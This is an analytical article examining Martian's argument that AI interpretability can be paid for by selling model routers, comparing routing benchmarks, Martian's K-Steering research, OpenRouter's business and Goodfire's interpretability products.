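# Etan Ginsberg's case that interpretability can be a profitable business

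## What have Ginsberg and Upadhyay said about interpretability as a business?

Interpretability is research that explains why an AI model produces the outputs it does. Developers build a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by letting a training process adjust billions of numbers until the model handles text well. They do not write the model's rules themselves, and they cannot simply read them off the numbers afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains a model by the computations inside it. The alternative, behavioural evaluation, judges a model from its inputs and outputs alone.

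Etan Ginsberg and Shriyash Upadhyay have argued since 2023 that a company can pay for interpretability by selling products that interpretability improves. Their company, Martian, began with a router, which is software that sends each request to one of several AI models based on expected quality and cost. A request to tidy up a list of dates can go to a cheap model and a hard programming problem to an expensive one. IBM Research's *An air traffic controller for LLMs* explains that routers can also take speed of response into account. The founders were early to this market, which was still a niche in 2023. By August 2026, Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* counted routers among the hottest areas in business technology. It cited a survey in which 62% of organisations said an unexpected AI expense had materially altered a business decision within the past year.

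Ginsberg and Upadhyay met in 2020 while doing AI research at the University of Pennsylvania, and both had already founded and sold language technology companies, according to FinSMEs' *Martian, Joint Interview with Co-CEOs Etan Ginsberg and Shriyash Upadhyay*. When Martian announced its first funding in November 2023, The Information described it as a five-person startup.

### The launch in November 2023

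Martian's early description of itself had little to do with routing. In a company profile on the funding tracker FounderLodge, attached to the November 2023 investment, Martian promised "a safer alternative to the transformer", the design underlying GPT-4 and nearly every other language model. It would perform as well as the transformer and be completely transparent. That would make models faster, cheaper and more accurate and, most importantly, allow guarantees about their behaviour, such as that a given AI will never break the law. Ginsberg's short biography on the same page repeats the aim in the first person. On this plan, interpretability is more or less the product itself, since Martian would use its understanding of models to build a better kind and sell it.

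The router gave the company a product to sell in the meantime. Martian gave a demonstration in March 2023 and launched publicly on 15 November with a press release, which Prosus, one of its investors, published as *Martian Invents Model Router that Beats GPT-4* (2023). In the release, Ginsberg connected interpretability to the product: "The better one understands these models, the more effectively you can route between them." Upadhyay spoke only of the scientific goal, a theory of machine intelligence as solid as logic or calculus. The boldest claim, that the router was "the first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability", is in the unsigned company text. Martian based this claim on model mapping, its name for a method of converting models into a simpler form that can be used to predict their performance.

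In the FinSMEs interview, published the same day, the founders jointly gave a slightly different reason for combining research with sales. They said each advance in understanding models had changed how people use AI, and they credited fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to an understanding of outputs and prompting to an understanding of inputs. By this reasoning, a powerful tool would be the best proof that somebody had understood something, so the product tests the science as well as funding it. They conceded that anyone can build a router, but said that building a good one is hard and attributed their advantage to a deeper understanding of how models operate.

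Ginsberg made a different case to buyers. In a video interview from about the same week, on Mike Vizard's *AI Leadership Insights*, Ginsberg explained routing through price differences between models, the nuisance of connecting to many suppliers, and the weekly arrival of new models that make old choices obsolete. Interpretability never came up. Asked how companies would put this into practice, Ginsberg offered to tune the router for large customers on their own results, such as how long users stay in an app. Using a signal like that doesn't require looking inside a model. This may just be sensible salesmanship, since buyers with large bills want smaller ones and have little reason to care how the seller achieves that. Still, the founders were counting on customers' money to fund the research.

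Andy Thurai, an outside analyst at Constellation Research, also had doubts about the customers. He told SiliconANGLE (*Martian debuts novel AI model mapping technology*, 2023) that Martian was one of several startups in the area. The founders had told FinSMEs that they invented model routing and were first to market. Thurai also said that many enterprises had already built their own systems for choosing a model. He thought there was a market for an outside supplier, but that persuading enterprises to trust its choices over their own research "might be a hard battle to win".

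### The incentive argument

The founders made their fullest case in an interview with Cerebral Valley, a technology newsletter. The interview is undated, but a reference to new Claude models "last week" and other details place it around March 2024. The newsletter does not identify which founder gave each answer.

They began with a test for whether a problem deserves anyone's effort. A hot-dog stand addresses hunger, which is important, but if one person does not open it another will, so little depends on that person. Work is valuable when people need it and nobody else would do it properly. Interpretability passes, they argued, because it is important whether or not AI is dangerous. If models are unsafe, people must understand them to fix them; if models are safe, understanding can prove it and remove a fear that would otherwise hold the technology back. And the large AI companies, in their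 view, had no good reason to do the work. The argument from there runs in five steps:

1. Companies spend most of their research money on whatever improves their main product. The largest AI companies sell capabilities, so they fund research that makes models more capable. This is a claim of fact, and budgets could confirm or refute it.
2. A router must predict how well a model will do on a request without running the model. This is also a claim of fact, about how the product works.
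3. The predictions improve as the understanding of the models improves. This is a claim of fact that experiments can test.
4. A company that sells routing therefore earns more when it understands models better, and will fund interpretability. The first half follows from steps 2 and 3. The second half is a forecast of how a company will behave.
5. The same understanding will make AI safer. This is a forecast.

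The founders drew a much stronger conclusion from the first step: "Without Martian, nobody else is going to do this." The argument doesn't need that conclusion, because a router company could have a good reason to fund interpretability even if the laboratories funded plenty of it themselves.

The second step matters because a company that sent every request to every model and kept the best answer would pay for all of them and save nothing. Martian claimed on its homepage in May 2024 that it alone could pick the best model without first running the others.

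Most of the trouble is in the third step, because "understanding" can mean two things. Suppose a router company gives two models a thousand database questions and finds that one of them does better. It now understands the models better in an everyday sense, and its router will improve, but it has done behavioural evaluation and learned nothing about the computations inside. The company has a commercial reason to study those computations only if doing so would improve its predictions more than spending the same money on further testing. The founders plainly meant understanding the computations. They described a colleague, a former doctoral student at Pennsylvania, who was working on ways to extract features and algorithms from transformers. This work was meant to improve routing in the short term and eventually let Martian turn whole models into readable programs. But they did not argue that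 it would improve routing more than ordinary testing would.

There is a similar gap before the fifth step. A router's customer pays to know which model will answer a tax question correctly at the lowest price. A regulator worried about safety wants to know whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried. The same research might serve both, but it need not. The founders' answer was to turn the model into a readable program. They asked readers to imagine a sorting algorithm known only by its inputs and outputs, which "generally sorts things but sometimes fails". Programmers could do little more than rephrase the inputs or patch particular failures. If they had the code, they could debug it, test its parts and prove things about it. If Martian could turn a transformer into code, that would help both the router and the regulator. But partial success is more likely in any given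 year, and improving the router and satisfying the regulator could then easily require different research.

The five steps give the company a reason to spend on research, but they don't make it profitable. To act on that reason, it also needs enough revenue from customers, as distinct from money from investors. The founders' statements cited here include no profit figure, but they do include forecasts about demand. The founders expected companies to train many more models on their own private data, which would increase the need for a way to choose among them. They also expected cheaper AI to raise total spending on AI. The economist William Stanley Jevons had noticed a similar effect with coal, when more efficient steam engines found more uses and total consumption rose. Finally, they expected small differences between models to matter a great deal for AI agents, which carry out long tasks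 by themselves. Their example was an agent that takes 100 steps with a 1% chance of error at each. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, so the figure is better read as an illustration than as an estimate.

These forecasts support the market for routers. Whether the market supports interpretability still depends on the third step.

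Martian repeated the argument in an unsigned post, *AI Safety vs Capitalism*, which probably dates from 2024. Plushcap, an index of company blogs, dates it to June 2026, but it gives the same day for a post about the release of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, so that is evidently not when Martian published them. The post opens with safety researchers leaving OpenAI. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that August that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of advanced AI had left. According to Plushcap's summary, Martian added that competition, as well as the product, pushes laboratories to put capabilities first. It argued that routing naturally encourages investment in interpretability and also favours smaller, specialised models. The incentive argument is therefore partly about how the whole industry is structured, with Martian as an example for other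 companies to follow.

### From routing to code

Around the start of 2026, Martian's homepage still listed the router as "our flagship tool", alongside a research lab and several other products. But the top of the page advertised $1 million "to understand what happens inside LLMs". This was a prize and grant programme for outside researchers, with a focus on code generation (using AI to write software).

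In the second part of the prize announcement, posted in December 2025, Martian called itself an "interp company" and then set out criticisms that a sceptic could reasonably make of the field. These were that many explanations fit the examples researchers built them on but fail elsewhere, that the successes are narrow, and that the methods take too much labour or computing power to keep up with the largest models. The sceptic could also say that interpretability "has yielded few tools that engineers actually rely on". As an example, Martian cited Google DeepMind, which had lowered the priority of a prominent technique for looking inside models after a much simpler method did better at a safety task.

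This is hard to reconcile with the launch release of 2023. Martian had spent two years selling its router as the first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability and might have offered it as the counterexample, but did not mention it. Instead, it called these problems hard but tractable and told entrants that interpretability succeeds only if it provides the tools that work best, in direct comparison with simple alternatives and "with no exceptions". That standard amounts to the missing part of the third step, and the founders had not applied it to their own argument in 2024.

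The announcement also gives a new account of where the money might come from. Martian hoped that practical results with code would attract it. A program either passes its tests or fails them, researchers can trace what it does line by line, and Martian called code generation the largest industrial use of language models. It said clear successes there would be "a powerful engine for further investment and progress". On this account a router company is no longer essential, because anyone's success could attract money, from investors or grants as easily as from customers.

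Martian's own work moved in the same direction. Plushcap lists a January 2026 post on ARES, open-source software for training coding agents. On 26 February, Martian launched Code Review Bench, which measures how well automated tools check code. Eisenkot (2026), in *Baz #1 in Precision in independent Code Review Bench*, welcomed it as independent of any single vendor, though Eisenkot was writing for a company that had just come first on one of its measures. For a later post, *Code Review Bench*, Martian analysed more than 500,000 proposed changes to open-source software. All of this work measures behaviour, which could guide interpretability research but does not explain what happens inside a model.

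By May 2026 Martian's homepage no longer mentioned routing. It instead carried an unsigned text, *Understanding Intelligence* (2026), which introduced the company as a team of researchers who had left the big laboratories. The text divided Martian's work into measurement, explanation and application, starting with the "rigorous study of model behavior". The company kept its 2023 ambition but expressed it with a new analogy. Martian wrote that people built bridges by trial and error long before Newton, but that no amount of such bridge-building would have produced a steam engine.

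On the same page, Martian applied AI research's "bitter lesson" to interpretability. The term comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human ingenuity. Martian argued that understanding the most advanced models will take enormous computing resources, so the research needs income on the same scale. In its view, consulting and one-off projects cannot provide that income, so the company would sell "products that scale with global LLM usage".

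This case differs from the one the founders made in 2024, and in one respect it is weaker. The incentive argument explained why a company would want to keep paying for interpretability, because its product would suffer if it stopped. The compute argument explains only why the company needs a great deal of money, which any widely used product could bring in, even one that does not depend on interpretability. A company with such a product would face the temptation Ginsberg and Upadhyay had seen in the laboratories to spend its research budget on whatever sells. The argument also favours the laboratories, which already own the computers and the products that grow most directly with the use of language models.

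## Do Martian's products depend on knowing how models work inside?

The founders' incentive argument depends on two claims: that a router must predict how well a model will do without running it, and that a deeper understanding of models improves those predictions. The first claim holds for routers that choose a model before any has answered, as Martian said its own did. Some other routers save money without predicting anything, by trying a cheap model first and moving to a more expensive one if the answer looks poor. Whether the second claim holds depends on how a router makes its predictions.

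### How a router chooses

Call the customer's request, or prompt, x, and a candidate model m. The router estimates two numbers for each pair: q(x,m), the quality of the answer m would give, and c(x,m), the cost of that answer. It then picks the model with the highest value of

q(x,m) − λ · c(x,m)

Here λ (lambda) sets how much the customer cares about money. If λ is zero, price doesn't matter. Suppose q is the probability of a right answer, and a right answer is worth 10 cents to the customer. Then λ is 10 per dollar, because an extra dollar has to buy at least ten more right answers to be worthwhile.

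Cost is easier to estimate than quality, since suppliers publish their prices and the router only has to estimate how long the answer will be. To estimate quality, a company can run every model once on a few thousand old prompts and keep the scores. Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts get similar lists. When a new prompt arrives, the router finds the old prompts most like it and averages each model's scores on them. This method, called nearest-neighbour routing, predicts performance on the new prompt without running the candidate models on it or looking inside them.

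A router that used interpretability would base its estimates on how models work inside. For example, if researchers found that a model adds numbers by a procedure that fails beyond ten digits, the router could send longer sums to another model before anyone had tested the first one on them. The incentive argument depends on interpretability providing this sort of advantage.

Martian's main published research on routing took the behavioural approach. In *ROUTERBENCH*, Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) built a public test for routers from 405,467 recorded model answers. Five of the eight authors, including Upadhyay, worked at Martian. They listed treating each model as an "input-output black box" as an advantage of routing. Their scoring rule is the one above with λ moved to the other term. They multiply predicted quality by λ, which they call the customer's willingness to pay, and subtract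 cost. A code example in tryAGI's *Cost-Optimized Routing* gives Martian's commercial router a setting called "willingness_to_pay", so the product apparently makes the same trade-off, but the setting doesn't show where the router's quality estimates come from.

Hu and colleagues tried a nearest-neighbour router and a small neural network, and both matched the best single model at similar or lower cost. But neither significantly beat a control that divides prompts among models at random, in the proportions that give the best average quality for the money. The routers did better on 800 queries from one of Martian's clients, an AI search company. They detected signs that a query was time-sensitive, such as "2024", and sent it to models that could search the internet. The clue was in the prompt, and one can know which models have web access without studying their computations.

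### What Martian has published about model mapping

The benchmark doesn't settle this question, because Martian could publish simple methods and keep a better one for its product. The company said it had a better method. Its launch release, reprinted as AIwire's *Martian Raises $9M for Advanced Model Mapping to Enhance LLM Performance* (2023), gave the example of turning a model from "numbers in matrices" into a program that people can read. Martian's *How The Router Works*, a customer documentation page, describes model mapping as converting a model into a new format while keeping "the properties we care about". The founders told Cerebral Valley that interpretability research was "powering our model router today".

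To check that claim, an engineer would need to know what the conversion takes in, what it produces, and how much worse the router performs without it. These descriptions don't include any of that. The documentation's wording is also loose enough to cover a nearest-neighbour router, because a table of a model's scores on old prompts is a simpler format than the model and keeps the one property routing depends on, the model's performance.

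Martian's later posts are more ambitious and more abstract. According to Plushcap's summary of Martian's *Scaling AI Interpretability*, the company proposed using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by their relationships to one another, to translate a model's representations into a form people can interpret. The method would use relationships in data "rather than internal model details", but the example given, the sparse autoencoder, suggests that model mapping still depends on internals. A sparse autoencoder splits the activity inside a model into recognisable features, so that people don't have to inspect it by hand. The post therefore describes real interpretability research. Plushcap's summary of Martian's *Model Mapping* likewise describes turning neural networks into transparent programs that engineers can verify. Neither summary reports that any of this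 improved a router.

Other evidence suggests that the router relied on how models behaved. The founders told Cerebral Valley that they had seen large gains from routing among only the models available from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company let customers inspect the commercial models it sold, so Martian could not have studied their internal computations. It might have learned something general from open models and applied it to closed ones, but the founders did not make that argument. Martian's *Benchmarking The Router* warned customers that early results might disappoint because the router would not yet have had a chance "to fit itself" to their application. For its reports to customers, Martian compared outputs side by side, looked up similar tasks in a database and measured which answers people preferred.

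In *RouteLLM* (2024), LMSYS compared Martian's router with free routers of its own. It had trained these on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, and for some versions it added comparisons made by a language model. The best of them matched Martian's router on MT Bench, a small set of conversation tasks, at over 40% lower cost. This was one benchmark, with two models to choose between, run by the people who had built the competing router, so it is weak evidence of which router was better for a typical customer. Still, if model mapping gave Martian a large advantage, it did not appear here against a method that learned from judgements of models' answers.

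LMSYS's routers also kept working when the researchers swapped in a different pair of models without retraining them, which suggests the routers had mostly learned which prompts are hard. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the same routers did little better than random routing until the researchers added about 1,500 questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data. The best router then cost 14% less than random routing for the same quality. In both cases, the routers learned from data about prompts and answers.

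A router needs only prediction, not understanding. Martian itself has since made this distinction, writing in *Understanding Intelligence* that theory "separates prediction from understanding".

### What better predictions could be worth

Interpretability might still make routers better, even if they work without it today. An invented example gives a sense of how much they could improve. A customer has 1,000 prompts and two models. The cheap model costs $0.001 per prompt and solves 700 of them, while the expensive one costs $0.02 per prompt and solves 850.

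| | Both solve | Only expensive solves | Only cheap solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 maths prompts | 140 | 180 | 10 | 70 |
| 600 other prompts | 510 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The expensive model is much better at maths, but the cheap one is slightly better at everything else. A router that can recognise a maths question already does well:

| Method | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
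| Expensive model for everything | 850 | $20.00 |
| Maths to the expensive model, the rest to the cheap one | 870 | $8.60 |
| Perfect routing | 900 | $4.80 |

Perfect routing sends the expensive model only the 200 prompts that it alone can solve, which costs $4.00, and sends the rest to the cheap model, which costs $0.80. No router can get more than 900 prompts solved, because neither model can solve the other 100.

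Deeper understanding can therefore add at most 30 right answers and $3.80 in savings to what routing by subject achieves. If a right answer is worth 10 cents, the most it can add is $6.80 per thousand prompts, compared with the $13.40 that routing by subject has already gained over using the expensive model alone. Finer testing, such as scoring algebra and geometry separately, could also capture some of that $6.80. But for a customer with ten million prompts a day, the full gain would be $68,000 a day, and the research would not have to be repeated for each prompt.

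Real data look much like this. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten routing methods using 21 datasets and 33 models. They put 20 small models in one pool, to see whether routing could raise accuracy, and 13 leading models in another, to study the trade-off between accuracy and cost. In the first pool, the four leading methods nearly tied. One of them, Avengers, sorts prompts into clusters and routes by cluster, without training a neural network. All four came close to the accuracy of giving each dataset to the model that is best at it. Li and colleagues concluded that much of the gain may come from telling broad subjects apart, such as mathematics and code. When they replaced the software that turns prompts into numbers with much weaker versions, the results barely changed.

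With the leading models, the best routers either raised average accuracy by up to 4% over GPT-5, the best single model in the pool, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Avengers-Pro, which also works by clustering, offered the best overall trade-off between accuracy and cost. Several methods did not beat GPT-5. One was the commercial router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one connection. Its accuracy was 24.7% lower than GPT-5's, though it chooses from OpenRouter's own list of models, which may explain part of the shortfall. A company can evidently sell a router that does worse on such tests than one good model. Li and colleagues did not test Martian's router.

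The same data could also support the founders. On 410 test prompts, about 12% of the total, at most three of the 20 small models found the right answer. Avengers picked a successful model for only 24.6% of these prompts, and EmbedLLM, another leading method, for 23.2%. Choosing at random would succeed at most 15% of the time, so these routers were not much better than guessing on the prompts where choosing well matters most. Perfect choices on these prompts would raise Avengers' overall accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Knowing why a particular model succeeds might help here, since these are the prompts where knowing a subject's best model helps least.

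Some of that gap can't be closed, though. The perfect router in these comparisons chooses after seeing the answers, so it gets credit for a model's lucky guesses, which no study of the model could predict. Li and colleagues suggested closing the rest with better estimates of difficulty and uncertainty. Those estimates could come from studying a model's internals or from more testing.

Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) of Google DeepMind found another weakness in *When is Routing Meaningful?*. Nearest-neighbour routers became more accurate when they could choose among specialist models, but they also became less stable, often sending a reworded version of the same question to a different model. In the same experiments, routers that chose by prompting a language model stayed stable under every kind of rewording, so there was already an alternative that didn't require studying the models' internals.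 The researchers also compared models by their scores on test prompts, reasoning that two models can differ in their internal numbers without behaving differently.

### Upadhyay's 2025 paper

Upadhyay co-wrote *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), which argues for routing while relying very little on interpretability. It claims that many specialised models would serve users better than a few giant ones. In its plan, "judge" models score other models' responses on qualities such as accuracy and legality, and routers use the scores to choose a model. The plan focuses on what models do well "rather than how they work internally". The paper allows for other methods of judging, but its example, asking a model to assess its own answers, is also behavioural.

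Quirke and colleagues make a version of the incentive argument in the paper. They write that a company running such a system must keep thorough and objective evaluations of the available models to route accurately. In the 2024 interview, the same commercial pressure was supposed to produce interpretability research. The paper's claim that it produces evaluations is much easier to believe, because a router company needs evaluations whatever method it uses.

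The paper does not explain how this fits with Martian's founding purpose. It comes closest in its section on open questions, which calls for "deeply understanding model capabilities beyond simple benchmarking". That could include work on internals, but the paper does not say so. Its section on alternative views considers whether routing companies might become monopolies themselves, whether the largest laboratories' legal status softens their profit motive, and whether general-purpose models are already good enough, but not whether routing gives anyone a reason to study how models work. The paper cites research on the value of exploring models' internal reasoning, but as a way to improve public trust.

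The two positions are compatible. Martian could route by behaviour today and hope that interpretability will improve its judges later. One of the paper's open problems would be a good place to start. A new model has little performance data, so a nearest-neighbour router has little to average. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), researchers could in principle study them on the day of release. For this to be worthwhile, they would have to learn more from the weights than from running test prompts for the same amount of time, and Quirke and colleagues do not propose that comparison.

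### Cost, reliability and compliance

Martian sold its products on lower costs, more reliable results and, later, faster compliance. Its cost figures date from 2023 and 2024 and use GPT-4 as the baseline. Its documentation reported an average saving of 20% on OpenAI's evaluations, and according to Plushcap's summary of Martian's launch post, the router outperformed GPT-4 on 91.8% of the tasks. In December 2023 the company advertised savings of "up to 98%+" on the same evaluations. By 2024 Martian's homepage advertised savings of between 20% and 97%. The founders' most striking example in the Cerebral Valley interview was a single task, answering questions from a customer's stored data. They said routing raised accuracy on it from about 70% to 95% at one-eightieth of GPT-4's cost.

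These numbers can all be true, since an average can be far from the best case. But the larger savings were largely due to GPT-4's high price. According to the launch release, GPT-4 cost 30 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. A customer who sent every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo would therefore have saved about 97% without a router, though probably with worse answers. It is more informative to compare Martian with a simple router at the same level of quality, such as the free ones LMSYS made. Those cut costs by over 85% on MT Bench, 45% on MMLU and 35% on a set of school maths problems, while keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance. To achieve this, LMSYS needed questions with known answers or a language model's judgements as well as people's votes, but these are all data about how models behave. Martian's savings are therefore not evidence that it was using anything more than behavioural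 data.

The founders' figure of a 37% chance of success for an agent that takes 100 steps is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the agent catches and repairs half of its mistakes, the rate of uncorrected errors per step falls from 1% to 0.5% and the chance of success rises to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 90%. Errors may also cluster. A model that gets every step wrong in one task out of a hundred, and every step right in the others, has the same 1% error rate but completes 99% of its tasks.

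The example does show why a small improvement at each step could be valuable. But to raise success from 37% to 61% by routing alone, a router would have to halve the error rate of a model that is already right 99% of the time. It would have to identify in advance the rare steps where that model fails and another succeeds, which is where Li and colleagues found routers weakest. Interpretability might help with that. Martian also sold more ordinary reliability. When the consulting firm Accenture announced its investment in Martian in 2024, the release said the router would automatically send prompts elsewhere when a model or supplier became unavailable, which only requires detecting that a service is down.

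Customers might most want to know what is happening inside a model when they check it for compliance. Martian launched Airlock, its compliance tool, together with its Accenture partnership. According to Plushcap's summary of Martian's announcement, the tool automates legal and safety checks on new models so that companies can adopt them sooner. On a later homepage, Martian told customers that they would know whether they could use a new model as soon as it came out. Neither description covers how the tool works.

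Many of the models a large company wants on release day are closed. Martian could not examine the computations inside those models, so Airlock must rely on testing their answers and reading the supplier's terms. Martian could also look inside open models, though neither description mentions doing so.

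## Who has paid for interpretability so far?

A company can fund research with money from customers, who pay for something they can use now, from investors, who pay for a share of what the company may earn later, or from donors, who want the research to exist. The founders Ginsberg and Upadhyay argue that interpretability can be profitable. Their argument depends on customers, because investors and donors can keep a laboratory open for years even if it isn't profitable.

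### Martian's investors and customers

Martian's best-documented money came from investors. NEA and Prosus Ventures co-led a $9 million seed round in November 2023, with Carya Venture Partners and General Catalyst also investing. The Information took the deal as a sign that venture capitalists saw a future in helping companies cut their AI bills. In the press release that AIwire reprinted, Quentin Clark of General Catalyst said that businesses adopting AI would need "specialized developer platforms". That reason would apply to any good router, whether or not it used interpretability.

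Accenture invested in Martian in September 2024 and did not disclose the amount. It planned to build Martian's router into its "switchboard" service, which lets clients test and deploy combinations of models. Accenture's release discusses cost, accuracy and reliability but never mentions interpretability. In it, Upadhyay said that most enterprises were finding AI applications too inaccurate to put into production, and that routing could make them accurate enough. The deal made Accenture a possible source of customers as well as an investor, but it came with no estimate of what Accenture's clients would spend on the router.

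Martian does not appear to have announced a funding round since then. Plushcap lists Martian's blog posts through June 2026, and none of the titles mentions a new round.

Martian charged customers $20 for every 5,000 requests, according to a 2024 profile by Speeda Edge, a business information service. Enterprises could negotiate a price for a specialised router or one that ran on their private cloud. At the standard price of 0.4 cents per request, Martian would have needed about 685,000 paid requests a day to bring in $1 million a year. A few large customers could provide that many, but the sources cited here don't include Martian's actual volume.

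Accenture's release and Speeda Edge give different counts of Martian's users. According to the release, engineers at more than 300 companies, "from Amazon to Zapier", had used Martian. Speeda Edge reports more than 300 engineers, at companies such as OpenAI, Amazon and Zapier. The second count could describe a much smaller business, since many of those engineers might work at the same few companies. Neither figure counts paying customers, and an engineer who tried the router once would count toward both.

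Martian went further when it announced its $1 million prize for interpretability research, claiming "substantial revenue" from products based on interpretability. Of its statements, this comes closest to what the founders set out to prove. It may be true, but none of the sources cited here gives a figure, names a customer or explains how the products use interpretability. If Martian meant its router, the claim also depends on model mapping having improved the router, and there is little public evidence that it did. Speeda Edge listed Martian as having ten employees or fewer, so revenue that is "substantial" for the company could still be a modest sum.

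### The research Martian has supported

Martian has produced interpretability research, whoever paid for it. One example is K-Steering, a method for controlling several of a model's behaviours at once. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three small open models, and four of the paper's five authors had ties to Martian.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can steer the model by changing these numbers while it writes. To get an expert tone, for example, they usually average the activations recorded when the model writes in that tone, subtract the average from when it doesn't, and add the difference to the model's activations. To get two tones at once, they can average the two differences, but this tends to weaken both tones.

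K-Steering instead trains one small neural network to recognise all the behaviours from the activations. While the model writes, the method works out which change to the activations would most improve the network's scores, and makes it:

a′ = a − α∇L

Here a stands for the original activations and a′ for the new ones. L is low when the network detects the wanted behaviours and none of the unwanted ones, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and α is the step size. Large steps can turn the output into nonsense, so Oozeer and colleagues had another language model score the output for coherence and searched for the largest step that kept the score acceptable.

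To measure success, they trained a second network on separate data to recognise the tones from the model's final layer. The table shows the average rise, in percentage points, in the probability this second network assigned to the wanted tones. Each cell lists K-Steering first and averaging second.

| Tones at once | OLMo 2 (7B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 37 / 11 | 17 / 12 | 46 / 24 |
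| Two | 21 / 13 | 17 / 12 | 9 / 12 |
| Three | 9 / 4 | 7 / 0 | 7 / 3 |

K-Steering did better in eight of the nine cases, though with three tones at once both methods had little effect. The measure probably favours K-Steering somewhat, because the method works by raising one network's score and a very similar network did the judging. Oozeer and colleagues also had a language model judge the text itself in 15 comparisons, picked because the two methods differed most there, and it chose K-Steering in 10. When they steered every layer instead of one, neither method was clearly better. K-Steering did less damage to the models' general ability. On a small set of exam questions, Llama's average accuracy stayed at 57.3% with K-Steering but fell as low as 52.8% with averaging.

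This research is still some way from being a product. Unlike Martian's published work on routing, it depends on access to a model's internals, so the method doesn't work on closed models. Oozeer and colleagues also released the code for free. They compared the method mainly with other steering methods, not with simply asking the model for a particular tone, which costs nothing and is what most customers would try first. Martian's prize announcement, which set out its standard for the field, called for the latter kind of comparison.

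Donors may also have funded some interpretability work. Plushcap's list includes a Martian post titled "AI Safety Grant Update", about purging corrupted capabilities across language models, but it isn't clear from the title whether Martian received or gave the grant.

Martian itself is the donor for the $1 million prize, which it offered both as grants for promising research and as awards for finished work, with an application deadline of 1 February 2026. It is unclear how much it set aside for each. None of the post titles on Plushcap's list announces a winner or a grant, although Martian could have chosen recipients without posting about it.

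The prize is also weak evidence for the claim that Martian has substantial revenue. A company that had raised $9 million two years earlier, plus whatever Accenture put in, would find it hard to promise $1 million to outsiders if it had no other income. But the prize money could just as well come from an unannounced investment or an outside sponsor.

### OpenRouter's customers

OpenRouter sells access to more than 400 models and shows how much a company can earn this way. It raised $113 million in May 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 billion, and three months later the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it. Neither side disclosed the price, but press reports ranged from above $7 billion to above $8 billion (Riley, 2026, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal*).

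Unlike Martian, OpenRouter has a reported revenue figure. Riley put it at close to $50 million a year in March 2026, up from about $19 million at the end of 2025. OpenRouter keeps about 5% of what its users spend on models, so they must have been spending roughly $1 billion a year through it. Its customers include Nvidia and Zoom. The reported figures are for revenue, not profit. A price of $7.5 billion would be 150 times the March figure, so Stripe was mostly paying for expected growth.

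In its announcement of the sale, OpenRouter (2026) listed what it offers: one interface, a wide choice of suppliers, monitoring, cost management, and routing that improves price, performance and uptime. Interpretability isn't on the list, and the company could provide everything on it without interpretability. OpenRouter also didn't need an exceptionally accurate router to grow, since its automatic router fell far behind GPT-5 in Li and colleagues' tests. Newer firms are selling much the same benefits. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round*, counted the startup TrustedRouter among a growing number of routing companies that promise lower costs and less dependence on any one model maker.

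OpenRouter's pricing also matters for the incentive argument, which assumes that a company earns more when its router gets better. Suppose better routing moves 1,000 requests from a model that costs $20 per thousand to one that costs $1. With a 5% cut, the router company's income from those requests falls from $1 to 5 cents, so it gains only if the savings attract enough new business. With Martian's 2024 flat fee, it would earn $4 in both cases, which gives it a stronger reason to find customers the cheapest adequate model. But $4 is four times what the cheap model costs, and customers are less likely to accept such a fee as models get cheaper.

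### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire is a better test of whether customers will pay for interpretability, because its products work by looking inside models. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024. McGrath had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, traces the company to an essay Ho published in December 2023, a month after Martian's launch. Ho argued that companies might "scale far more quickly than a non-profit", and that startups working on short-term safety problems would become well placed to work on long-term ones. This is close to Ginsberg and Upadhyay's position, but Goodfire sells interpretability directly rather than through a router.

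Investors have backed interpretability heavily. Goodfire raised a $7 million seed round in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by B Capital and joined by Salesforce and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. That round was more than 16 times the size of Martian's seed funding.

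Much less is known about Goodfire's income from customers. Its first main product, Ember, launched in December 2024 and let developers find and adjust the features inside two open Llama models. A developer could turn up a feature for conciseness or detect when a user was asking for code. Contrary Research lists prices of $0.35 per million tokens (the pieces of words that models process) for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger, with a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer who used the larger model at that limit continuously for a year would have paid about $50,000. Goodfire would have needed 20 such customers to make $1 million, so any large revenue must have come from separate contracts or later products.

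The product also had a technical problem. In Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said that steering through its first interface "fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". The company went back to research to improve it. Goodfire has since added Silico, which plans and runs model experiments for researchers, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.

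A more successful case is Rakuten, one of Japan's largest online retailers. Rakuten uses Goodfire's technology to find personal information in its users' queries, so that it doesn't pass private data to outside model suppliers. Deng said the system had been live for a few months by February 2026 and checked all queries every day. It relies on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds almost no delay, whereas the common alternative is to have a second language model read every query.

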